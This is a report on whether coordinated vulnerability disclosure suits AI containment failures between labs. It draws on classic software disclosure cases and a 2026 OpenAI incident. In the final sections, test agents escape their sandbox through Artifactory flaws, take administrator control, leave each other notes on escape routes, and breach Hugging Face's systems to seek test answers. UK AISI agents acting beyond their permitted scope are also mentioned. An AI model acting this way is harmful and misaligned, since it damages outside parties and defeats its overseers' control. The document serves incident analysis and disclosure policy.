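# Coordinated disclosure of AI containment failures between labs

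## Agent evaluations, containment and coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Asking a model questions reveals only part of what it can do, so testers also give it tools and a target. In such an *agentic evaluation*, the model acts as an *agent*, using tools such as a command line over many steps to complete a task. Its operators intend it to stay within some boundary. If it acts on systems outside that boundary, whatever the cause, the event is a *containment failure*.

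Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted on systems belonging to outsiders. AI labs can use the same software and hire the same contractors, so a fault that one lab finds may also exist in another lab's test environment. Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades and handle it through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Whether CVD suits containment failures depends on what fails, which in turn depends on how the tests work.

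### How an agentic cyber evaluation runs

A common task is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security students also use for practice. The organisers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system with deliberate weaknesses, and the player has to reach it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's models were doing this kind of exercise in the runs behind the company's July disclosure. Testers like the format because a short script can check whether the player has the right flag.

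The flag is often inside a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics real systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise to compare a new range with an existing one. The institute tested seven models on the two ranges over 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers repeat runs because an agent may take a different route each time.

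A language model by itself only produces text. The software, machines, prompts and network settings in which an evaluation runs are called the *evaluation harness*, and they turn that text into action. The harness gives the model the task, then executes each command the model writes and returns the output, until the agent finds the flag or runs out of time or budget. A lab may build its own harness or rely on a *third-party evaluator*, a company or public institute outside the lab that builds or runs evaluations of its models. Examples are UK AISI and Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for Anthropic. A single run can therefore combine one organisation's model, another's harness and software from several more, which makes it harder to tell who is at fault for a failure and who should be told about it.

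The agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. UK AISI used virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on physical ones, to separate the agents from the rest of its infrastructure. Operators decide separately whether to block outgoing network access, limit it to a few destinations, or leave it open. UK AISI left it open in this exercise so that agents could download the tools they needed and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The institute already had fine-grained network controls for all its other evaluations.

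When an agent's network is closed, the containment boundary is technical, and an agent that reaches the internet has crossed it. When the network is open, much of the boundary consists of what the operators authorised the agent to do, and even a sound sandbox does not enforce those limits. A *scope violation* is a containment failure in which the technical boundary held or was deliberately open, but the agent did things it was not authorised to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes the same distinction between the summer's cases. In Irregular's environment, a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet, whereas UK AISI had connected them on purpose.

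Testers also switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public. Developers usually release models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. UK AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can disable them, and Anthropic describes running without such safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. To measure the most its model can do, a lab has to remove the filter. If a filter stops an agent halfway through an attack, testers learn that the filter works but not whether the agent could have finished.

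That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it relies heavily on containment. The model most likely and best able to attack something is carrying out an attack, and the sandbox, network settings and instructions must keep that attack within the range. When they fail, outsiders who never agreed to take part are exposed. An *affected party* is a person or organisation outside the test whose systems, accounts or data an agent touched, and it may not be a customer of the lab.

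### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is the fullest practical account of CVD. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. An invented case shows the sequence the guide recommends.

Mara, a security researcher, discovers that ParcelBox, a file-sharing program, lets strangers download private files by guessing the files' numbers. She is the *finder*. She writes privately to Tarn Software, the *vendor* that makes ParcelBox. Tarn confirms the flaw and says that a patch will take six weeks. They agree on a publication date. Before then, Mara tests the patch, and she and Tarn each draft an *advisory*, a structured notice of what is affected, how to check for the flaw and what to do about it. They show each other their drafts. On the agreed day, Tarn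 releases the patch and they both publish their advisories.

After the advisory is published, a law firm that runs ParcelBox on its own server (a *deployer*) stays exposed until it installs the patch, and attackers can read the advisory too. CERT/CC therefore treats CVD as a process in which publication is only one event. It reduces the process to two questions that participants keep asking: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else who needs to know.

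The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers much of the same ground. It gives vendors requirements and recommendations for receiving vulnerability reports and publishing information about remedies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps. The stated goal of ISO/IEC 29147 is to reduce the risk from exploited flaws. It is written for vendors who want to protect the users of their own products and services, which matters when the injured party is not one of those users.

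The six weeks in which Mara and Tarn keep quiet are an *embargo*, an agreed period in which those told of a flaw keep it confidential. It gives Tarn time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may discover the same flaw independently, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC regards an embargo as effectively moot once the flaw is public, whether or not the vendor has finished the fix.

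If Tarn never answers, or Mara suspects that five other programs contain the same flaw, she can turn to a *coordinator*, a neutral body that finds the affected vendors and manages contact and timing among them. CERT/CC does this work, as do CISA and other national response teams. A coordinator can also test a flaw independently when the finder and the vendor disagree about whether it exists or how serious it is.

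The advisories for ParcelBox will carry a *CVE*, a public identifier for one vulnerability in a particular product. With it, Tarn, the law firm and the maker of a scanning tool can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) let authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers, and require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected.

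Finally, Tarn may want to warn a few large customers early without letting the news spread further. Security teams use the *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP) for this, from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The protocol defines four labels for how far a recipient may pass information on.

- **TLP:RED** confines information to the individual recipients.
- **TLP:AMBER** permits sharing on a need-to-know basis within the recipient's organisation and with its clients. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
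- **TLP:GREEN** permits sharing within a wider community, though not through public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows has to ask the sender. The difference between the two amber labels could matter a good deal to an AI lab, because a contractor that receives a warning under AMBER may pass it to its other client labs if they need it to protect themselves, but may not do so under AMBER+STRICT.

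### Vulnerability, incident and behaviour

The guessable file numbers in ParcelBox are a *vulnerability*, which CERT/CC defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. StandICT.eu's *Vulnerability disclosure* reproduces a very similar ISO definition. A vulnerability exists until somebody fixes it, whether or not anyone has used it.

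If a thief uses the flaw to download the law firm's contracts, that is an *incident*, which in CERT/CC's terms is a violation or attempted violation of a security policy, whether or not it involves a vulnerability. An incident has a date and usually a victim, and a patch can't undo it. The law firm needs to know soon which files left its server, even if Tarn's patch is still weeks away. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Response (VR)* says that vulnerability response deals with reports of flaws in products, while incident response is more general and can include other security events, such as an intrusion into a network.

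Suppose instead that the thief was an AI agent, that the theft happened during a test, and that nobody had authorised the agent to go near the law firm. Another question is then how readily the model does this sort of thing. This is a *tendency* in the model's behaviour, and the evidence for it is different. Mara can send Tarn steps that reproduce the ParcelBox flaw on demand, whereas a tester who suspects a tendency has a rate observed in one setting. UK AISI found actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of its 122 runs, and said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts. A developer can retrain the model or give it stricter instructions, but can then report only that the behaviour has become rarer in the tests it ran.

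One could stretch "vulnerability" to cover all this, since the standard definitions mention behaviours. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, prefer the broader word "flaw", which covers conditions or behaviours that allow violations of safety policies as well as security policies. A broad word is useful on a reporting form, because the person filling it in may not know what they have found, but it is less useful for deciding whom to tell.

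OpenAI's July disclosure described three problems that mattered to different parties. Its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The flaw mattered to the software's maker and everyone else who ran it, the intrusion mattered to Hugging Face, and the models' readiness to continue beyond the test environment mattered to anyone evaluating models of similar ability. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, a patch does not make a model more restrained, and better model behavior does not protect other users of the unpatched software from human attackers.

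Existing reporting channels tend to accept only part of such an event. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. CERT/CC's form took vulnerabilities and CISA's took security incidents, while a few public databases accepted almost anything. Eight of the 12 coordinated across organisations to some extent, but they found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to several developers' models has to tell each developer separately. They studied deployed systems, whereas a containment failure happens inside a private test. The lab or its evaluator may be the only party holding the records, and an outside researcher like Mara may never get the chance to find the failure.

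### What the practice assumes

CVD assumes that there is an identifiable product, a vendor able to fix it, and users who can install the fix. CERT/CC says the vendor is usually the party best suited to correct a flaw at its origin, and CISA's definition of a supplier, borrowed from the CVE Program, describes an entity that can typically investigate reports and develop fixes.

The first difficulty is that CVD is mainly about repairing products, and a containment failure may not be a flaw in a product. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an *instance*, which is a specific deployment of it. If an administrator sets the wrong permissions on one server, that makes the server vulnerable but not the product. The CVE Program's rules similarly recommend treating an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented change from the default that an authorised user made. They also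 recommend against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available, which would seem to exclude a harness that a lab wrote for its own use. The rules forbid deciding solely on the type of technology, so a flaw is not excluded just because it involves AI. Where the answer remains unclear, they favour assigning an identifier.

CERT/CC also does not confine CVD strictly to products. It notes that the operator of a misconfigured service can often fix it immediately, and that a disclosure process can still handle the report, although public disclosure of such faults is less common. Not disclosing a fault may do little harm when it affects a single website, but if a contractor quietly corrects a setting that it also used for three other labs, those labs never learn that they should check their old runs.

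There may also be no vendor able to supply a fix. CERT/CC met this problem before agents were an issue, when it published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. Inputs could be crafted to make any such classifier misclassify. CERT/CC could not say whom to coordinate with, because the inventors of the method had not deployed it in anything and nobody had a list of the products that used it. It concluded that the usual approach, which assumes the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some problems in AI. A tendency in one lab's model is easier to handle in one respect, because that model has a known developer. But if models from several labs share the tendency, there may be no common component to repair.

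A lab that hears of another lab's failure may have to check a network setting, search old transcripts, or rewrite its agents' instructions rather than install a fix. An advisory could still help, provided that someone writes one and knows where to send it.

Not all containment failures clearly meet the three assumptions. A flaw in commercial software that several labs run looks like an ordinary case for CVD. Someone can correct a wrong setting in a contractor's harness, but there may be no product in the usual sense. When an agent with permitted internet access oversteps its task, it is not obvious that any product is flawed, or what a patch would contain.

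## How multi-vendor disclosure works in software, and where it broke down

Suppose the flaw Mara found in ParcelBox comes from a code library that forty other companies also use in their products. Tarn Software can still patch ParcelBox in six weeks, but anyone who compares the old and new versions can then see what changed and use the flaw against the other companies' customers. Such a flaw calls for *multi-party disclosure*, a form of CVD in which several vendors must prepare fixes for the same or related flaws.

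FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) collect the best current practice for multi-vendor cases. FIRST wrote them with an agency of the US Commerce Department because the ISO standards deal mainly with one finder reporting to one vendor. CERT/CC's *Vultron* is a proposed formal protocol for the same work, meant to let organisations with different tracking systems handle a case together. It is still a research project, which CERT/CC describes as not yet ready for production use, so its rules record what experienced coordinators think participants should do, not always what participants have agreed to.

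### Finding the vendors and agreeing on a date

The first step is to find out who has the flaw. FIRST calls the library's maintainers the *upstream* vendor and Tarn a *downstream* one. Tarn and the other forty companies are *peers*, as are firms that wrote their own code for the same purpose and made the same mistake. An upstream vendor may know who its downstream vendors are, but peers may have no dealings with each other. FIRST warns that a vendor may not know which peers share its problem, or may withhold information because it sees a competitive advantage in doing so.

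An example in the guidelines is httpoxy, a flaw in software that connects web servers to other programs. People discovered it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how many implementations had it until an exploit was found in the wild in 2016. That investigation led to 14 CVE identifiers.

Most of FIRST's remedies involve preparation. Vendors should keep an inventory of the third-party components they use, know who their peers are, and set up contacts up and down the supply chain. When several coordinators work on the same case, FIRST recommends that one lead. The guidelines also say that a flaw in an internal or experimental product with no outside users needs no coordination, unless a similar product might contain it or it is a new class of weakness. That exception could well cover flaws in an AI lab's private evaluation harness.

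Somebody then has to decide which of the affected companies to tell. Under Vultron, all known vendors of affected software should take part, but the group should be no larger than the case needs, to limit the risk of leaks. New participants should accept the existing embargo before seeing the report. If the embargo on Mara's flaw has three weeks left and one vendor's policy is to publish everything after seven days, the others can either ask that vendor to accept the longer embargo or wait two weeks before telling it. They can also delay telling a company with a history of leaks, in the extreme case until the flaw is made public. CERT/CC raises a similar concern about companies that must by law pass vulnerability reports to a government.

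Some vendors will share a report only with other vendors of affected products. CERT/CC accepts this for simple cases but argues for a wider group when a flaw affects multiple industries or critical infrastructure, or when the people who understand it best don't work for those vendors.

Forty-one companies will rarely want the same publication date. Under Vultron's rule, the shortest proposed embargo applies at first. If Mara will keep quiet for 30 days and Tarn wants 90, they already agree on the first 30. Tarn is better off accepting those 30 days and using them to argue for more than refusing and having no embargo, since Mara is free to publish. Settling a date in a small group and asking each newcomer to accept it is also easier than negotiating with everyone at once.

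An embargo of this kind is a social agreement with no contract behind it, unlike a non-disclosure agreement. Any participant can leave at any time. The main penalty is that others may exclude it from later cases, and FIRST suggests that sharing communities could expel members who leak. These penalties only matter to organisations that expect to need each other again.

### Leaks and joint publication

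Vultron rules out starting an embargo once the flaw or a working exploit is public, or once attackers are using it. CERT/CC treats an existing embargo as over once there is a leak or evidence of attacks. Vendors then have to publish what they have, even if it is only a workaround. FIRST recommends that they issue an interim advisory and, where possible, talk with the finder about how much has become public.

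A vendor can also take a middle course and announce that a serious flaw exists and when the fix will arrive, without hinting at how the flaw works. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, said that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Users had five days to find their copies and arrange for someone to update them. According to FIRST, this kind of notice is common when many vendors are affected and confidentiality is hard to maintain.

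The last step is to publish together. FIRST warns vendors that releasing a fix can disclose the same flaw in other vendors' components, which is the danger to the other forty companies in Mara's case. KRACK, a group of flaws in Wi-Fi encryption, is the standard example of early patching. The finder, Mathy Vanhoef, let OpenBSD release a fix in August 2017, weeks before the agreed publication on 16 October. He later called that a bad decision because others could have rediscovered the flaw from the patch.

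However, CERT/CC may publish before every vendor is ready, once enough of them have a fix. It considers their market share, how fixes reach users, and any danger to public safety, but offers no formula for the decision. The customers of late vendors bear the risk of publication and have no say in it.

### Vultron's vendor and public states

With so many vendors working at different speeds, it is of little use to call a whole case "fixed" or "open". CERT/CC's *Case State Model Definition* therefore tracks each vendor separately. A vendor is in one of four states:

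- **Unaware:** it does not know that its product has the flaw.
- **Aware:** it knows, but has no fix ready.
- **Fix ready:** it has a fix, but users have not installed it.
- **Fix deployed:** the fix is running on the vulnerable systems.

Three further facts are the same for all participants: whether the public knows of the flaw, whether anyone has published an exploit, and whether anyone has observed attacks. These facts have eight possible combinations, so with the four vendor states there are 32 possible states in all. In Mara's case, Tarn might have a fix ready while a peer is still unaware of the flaw, even though the three facts are the same for both.

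Some of these states do not last, because a vendor seldom remains unaware of a flaw once it is public, and publishing an exploit makes the flaw public. But many flaws spend a long time in the state where a fix exists and users have not installed it. Once a system has the fix, attacks that use the flaw should fail. CERT/CC points out that this is easy to confirm for one machine and much harder for the last of several million.

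The order of events also shows how well a disclosure went. Ideally, users have the fix before the public hears of the flaw, but this requires a vendor that can update its customers' systems without their help. Customers usually have to learn that a fix exists before they can install it, so the realistic goal is to have the fix ready before the public knows of the flaw. The worst outcome is an attack before the vendor has heard of the flaw.

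### The DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to make a name server store a false address, which would let an attacker redirect web traffic or intercept email. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that some of his test attacks took as little as ten seconds. The weakness was in the design of the protocol. Kaminsky explained in eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* that vendors whose software follows the design exactly will all have the same bug.

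Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most common DNS software. CERT/CC and a few others heard of the flaw on 19 March. On 31 March, 16 researchers gathered by Kaminsky and Vixie met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. They included people from the US government and engineers from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft, and some travelled there without knowing what the bug was. The group agreed to release their patches on the same day, so that no vendor's patch would help attackers exploit other vendors' software before it was patched.

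*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study for CERT, describes how CERT, as coordinator, found the remaining vendors. It first sent a survey with no technical details to find companies that had written their own DNS software. A second message explained the flaw and the timetable. CERT contacted roughly 150 vendors in all. The survey was a clever way to build a list, because companies could say whether they might be affected without learning what the flaw was.

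Even so, the list may have had gaps. CERT/CC recorded that it notified Check Point, whose products turned out not to be vulnerable, on 5 May. For Blue Coat Systems, whose products were vulnerable, the record has no notification date, only a company statement dated 14 July, six days after publication. This suggests Blue Coat learned of the vulnerability when the public did, although the missing date does not prove it.

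The patch helped keep the flaw secret because it made the attack far harder without revealing Kaminsky's new technique. Before the patch, an attacker who wanted to plant a false address had to guess a number that the name server attached to its request, which had 65,536 possible values. Patched servers also sent each request from an unpredictable port, with about 16,000 possibilities, so the attacker had to guess among about a billion combinations. Rich (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS*, called it a "really strange situation" that the fix did not immediately reveal the vulnerability.

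The precaution was not new either. FIRST notes that the DNS program djbdns had used random ports since 1999 and that people had stressed their importance on public mailing lists, yet many other programs did not use them until 2008. Because random ports were an old and sensible precaution, a patch that added them revealed little about the flaw. The other vendors could also have added them nine years earlier if someone had pressed them to.

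The vendors released their patches on 8 July, the same day CERT/CC published *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The flaw had stayed secret among well over a hundred companies for 111 days after CERT's first contact. The next stage went less well. Schneier's *The DNS Vulnerability* describes the plan, which was to give users a month to install the patch before Kaminsky explained the flaw at the Black Hat security conference.

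Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. Many of them had heard nothing until that day, and some doubted that he had found anything important. System administrators also complained, because the patch did not work properly with certain corporate firewalls and they had to weigh that disruption against a danger nobody would describe to them. Kaminsky briefed two of the sceptics, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, by telephone and convinced both. But another researcher, Halvar Flake, believed that public speculation would help people understand the threat, and published his own guess. In the commotion that followed, a detailed explanation appeared on the website of Ptacek's employer. The company soon removed it, but by then it had spread.

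That was on 21 July, 13 days after the patch. Exploit code was available two days later. Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July, while CircleID's *Kaminsky DNS Bug Disclosure* lists reports of possible attacks on 28 July. Kaminsky estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable when he gave his talk on 6 August.

Faber measured the patching from network traffic. Among the home machines in the data, 70 per cent were vulnerable at the start and 47 per cent after the first weekend. Servers were patched more slowly, with the vulnerable share falling from 62 per cent to about 25 per cent after a month. Faber concluded that the long private phase had added only minimal risk and that 30 days between patch and explanation would have been enough. The leak allowed attacks to begin before users had finished patching.

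The private phase worked because the participants had agreed to it and each had something to lose from a leak. After 8 July, secrecy depended on researchers who had made no such agreement and knew roughly where to look. US officials took part from the March meeting onwards, and their involvement seems to have caused no trouble. The patch was only a stopgap. JVN's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a Japanese record of the case, lists a US budget office memorandum of 22 August that required federal agencies to draft plans for securing their DNS.

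### Heartbleed, 2014

Six years later, the OpenSSL project had to deal with Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. FIRST cites Heartbleed as an example of why multi-party disclosure needed its own guidelines. The OpenSSL team was small, but a large share of the world's secure websites used its library.

Mark Cox, a member of the OpenSSL team, published a timeline shortly after the event. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw on 1 April 2014, and the team planned to release a fix on 9 April. Google also told some infrastructure providers under embargo, though OpenSSL did not know which ones or when. Over the weekend before publication, Cox informed the Linux distributor Red Hat, which then told other distributors that a security issue was coming but gave no details.

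On 7 April the Finnish national cyber security centre contacted OpenSSL about the same flaw. Researchers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, had found it independently within days of Google's report. Two discoveries so close together made it more likely that an attacker had also found the flaw or soon would, so OpenSSL published the fix that day, before most Linux distributors had packages ready.

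The finders had given early warnings to whoever they happened to know. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other websites, had patched its systems before publication, but Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business had not. For part of 8 April, outsiders could extract users' passwords from Yahoo's servers. The White House said the US government also learned of the flaw from the public announcement. The Canada Revenue Agency closed its online services on 8 April, but an intruder had already used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers.

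Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. They saw the first attacks within a day of the flaw's disclosure and found no sign of widespread exploitation before then. Publishing early was probably right, since a flaw that others have rediscovered is hard to keep secret. The uneven warning beforehand caused the avoidable damage. OpenSSL could have given everyone a few days' notice without details, as it did in 2016, although in April 2014 it had very little time left to do so.

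### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 to 2018

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them in advance. The discarded guesses left traces that one program could use to work out secret data belonging to another. Nearly every modern computer had at least one of the flaws, and fixing them involved chipmakers, cloud providers, and the developers of operating systems and browsers.

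Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but AMD later told Congress that Project Zero had extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. Several academic groups discovered the flaws independently during the wait. Rediscovery had ended the Heartbleed embargo, but it did not end this one because these groups joined the embargo.

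The secret leaked through Linux, whose developers work in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs, and outsiders wondered why. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's processors did not need the change, which gave a good idea of what was wrong with Intel's. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported the story on 2 January. Google and the chipmakers published the next day, six days ahead of schedule and 216 days after Horn's report.

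Many participants heard about the flaws only near the end of the seven months, and others heard nothing. The FreeBSD project, which maintains an operating system, said it received its first notice in late December. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the press, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft had been preparing for months. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had briefed the Linux distributors separately and kept them from working together. Even the companies with the longest notice had trouble. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

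Even CERT/CC found out only at publication. Its first public note advised users to replace their processors. It soon changed this advice to installing updates, but the alarming version had already circulated widely. A coordinator brought in late is no better informed than any other reader of the news, but people will still treat its advice as authoritative.

Congress most wanted to know why the government had not been told either. On 24 January 2018, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asking who had imposed the embargo and whom it covered. Intel replied that it had not told US-CERT, the government's response team, before publication because it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. Google's parent, Alphabet, said it had left that decision to the chipmakers. The *Wall Street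 Journal* reported that Intel had given early notice to customers including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

The Senate Commerce Committee discussed the same question at a hearing on 11 July 2018, where Art Manion spoke for CERT/CC and Joyce Kim for Arm. Kim testified that Arm had focused on assessing the flaws and working with affected customers, some of them in China. Several senators were unhappy that foreign companies could have known about the flaws before the US government.

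By the usual standard, Intel had a reasonable case for not telling US-CERT, since it could not repair a processor and every extra participant added risk. But the government was also a very large user of the processors and was responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and CERT/CC argues for a wider group in such cases. Each company had left the decision to the others, so nobody told the government.

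### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events. Developers tend to add such components early and then forget them, and by 2021 Log4j was in a vast number of commercial products. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to log a short piece of text. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reconstructed the case in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

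Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The volunteers who maintained Log4j developed the fix in a public code repository, as they did all their work, so anyone watching could have seen the changes from the end of November. Somebody published an exploit on 9 December, and Apache had released a fixed version by the following day. Cloudflare later found records of attempts to exploit the flaw dating from 1 December, more than a week before it became widely known.

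The embargo lasted only 15 days, even though very few people were part of it. Apache gave no advance warning to the makers of products that contained Log4j, and it would have struggled to do so, because nobody had a list of them. Many makers did not know that their own products contained it, since it was often inside a component from another supplier. They spent December searching their products while attackers scanned the internet. The first fix was also incomplete, and Apache released three more versions by 28 December. The board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer.

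Log4Shell also led to a dispute about governments, though in the opposite direction from the one over Meltdown. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, which Chinese media attributed to its failure to report Log4Shell promptly. Alibaba's engineer had gone to the maintainer first, as finders are expected to do under CVD.

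Log4Shell is the hardest of these cases to imagine going well. A private repository would have hidden the fix, but thousands of product makers would still have needed a warning, too many to keep the vulnerability secret. Component inventories would probably have helped more than a longer embargo, because a company that knew where it used Log4j could have started updating on the first day.

### When an embargo holds

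The last weeks of the Meltdown case showed that an embargo can fail to protect people even if it holds, so the table covers what made the preparation useful as well as what kept it secret.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can identify the affected vendors | DNS: CERT used a survey without details and contacted about 150 vendors | Log4Shell: nobody knew which products contained the library |
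| The fix does not reveal the flaw before publication | DNS: the patch introduced a familiar precaution on a single day | Meltdown and Log4Shell: developers worked in public; KRACK: one vendor patched early |
| Nobody outside the group finds the flaw, or those who do join it | Meltdown and Spectre: academic finders joined the embargo | Heartbleed: a second discovery forced early release |
| Those who must act get similar notice | DNS: vendors had weeks or months, with possible gaps | Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre: some large companies prepared while others knew nothing |
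| Coordinators and governments with a role to play hear early | DNS: CERT and US officials took part from March | Meltdown and Spectre: CERT/CC and US-CERT learned at publication |
| Secrecy ends when the fix is out, or users can patch before details spread | None of the four fully | DNS: details leaked after 13 days, with many servers unpatched |

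## A software flaw in the sandbox: OpenAI, Artifactory and Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 started with flaws in ordinary commercial software, which is the kind of problem CVD exists to handle. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies for internal use. OpenAI ran this copy of Artifactory itself, so it also had to install any updates.

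The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, then broke into Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold the test answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The first report to JFrog

According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. While restoring it, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*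 (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI then followed CVD practice for finders. It took the compromised copy offline on 5 July, blocked the vulnerable functions in the rebuilt copy, and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a separate flaw in the same program.

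The vulnerability was handled quickly, but OpenAI had found two problems on 5 July: a flaw in Artifactory, and a group of agents that had spent weeks looking for ways out and leaving each other notes about what they found. JFrog could repair only the first. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the communication between agents at the time. A lab that treats a containment failure purely as a software bug has every reason to restart its tests once it has blocked the bug. That was probably the most damaging mistake in the case, and nothing in CVD would have caught it.

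### How the two companies found each other

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face told users that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week", meaning on or after Monday 13 July. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It suggested a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly downloadable one, and did not mention that the attack might have come from a lab's own test.

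This notice dates from 16 July. It is sometimes dated 20 July, the day Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered it, but that article refers to a blog post from "late last week".

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, alerts about new activity inside its network set off another investigation, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, each company had held part of the evidence for days. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

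OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It said that its models had used a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the vendor, in third-party software that served as a package proxy. It had reported the flaw and was working with the vendor on a patch. Unlike OpenSSL's advance notice in 2016, the statement did not give administrators the product's name or a date for the fix, but an attacker could have used the description to draw up a fairly short list of candidates.

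### The fix of 27 July

The missing details came out six days later, and from then on the case looks like ordinary CVD. JFrog is authorized to assign its own CVE identifiers, and its security advisory list has 13 new Artifactory records dated 27 July, each with the affected versions and the fixed version. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), which JFrog published the same day, says that cloud customers already had the fix and that the company had told self-hosted customers to upgrade. OpenAI confirmed on 28 July that Artifactory was the product.

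Other organisations could now respond to the flaws. The scanning tool from the security company Tenable had an entry for them, and the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC) issued an advisory on 31 July. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) linked to OpenAI's incident page so that administrators could see why the update mattered. CVD's assumptions about product, vendor and users all held for this part of the incident.

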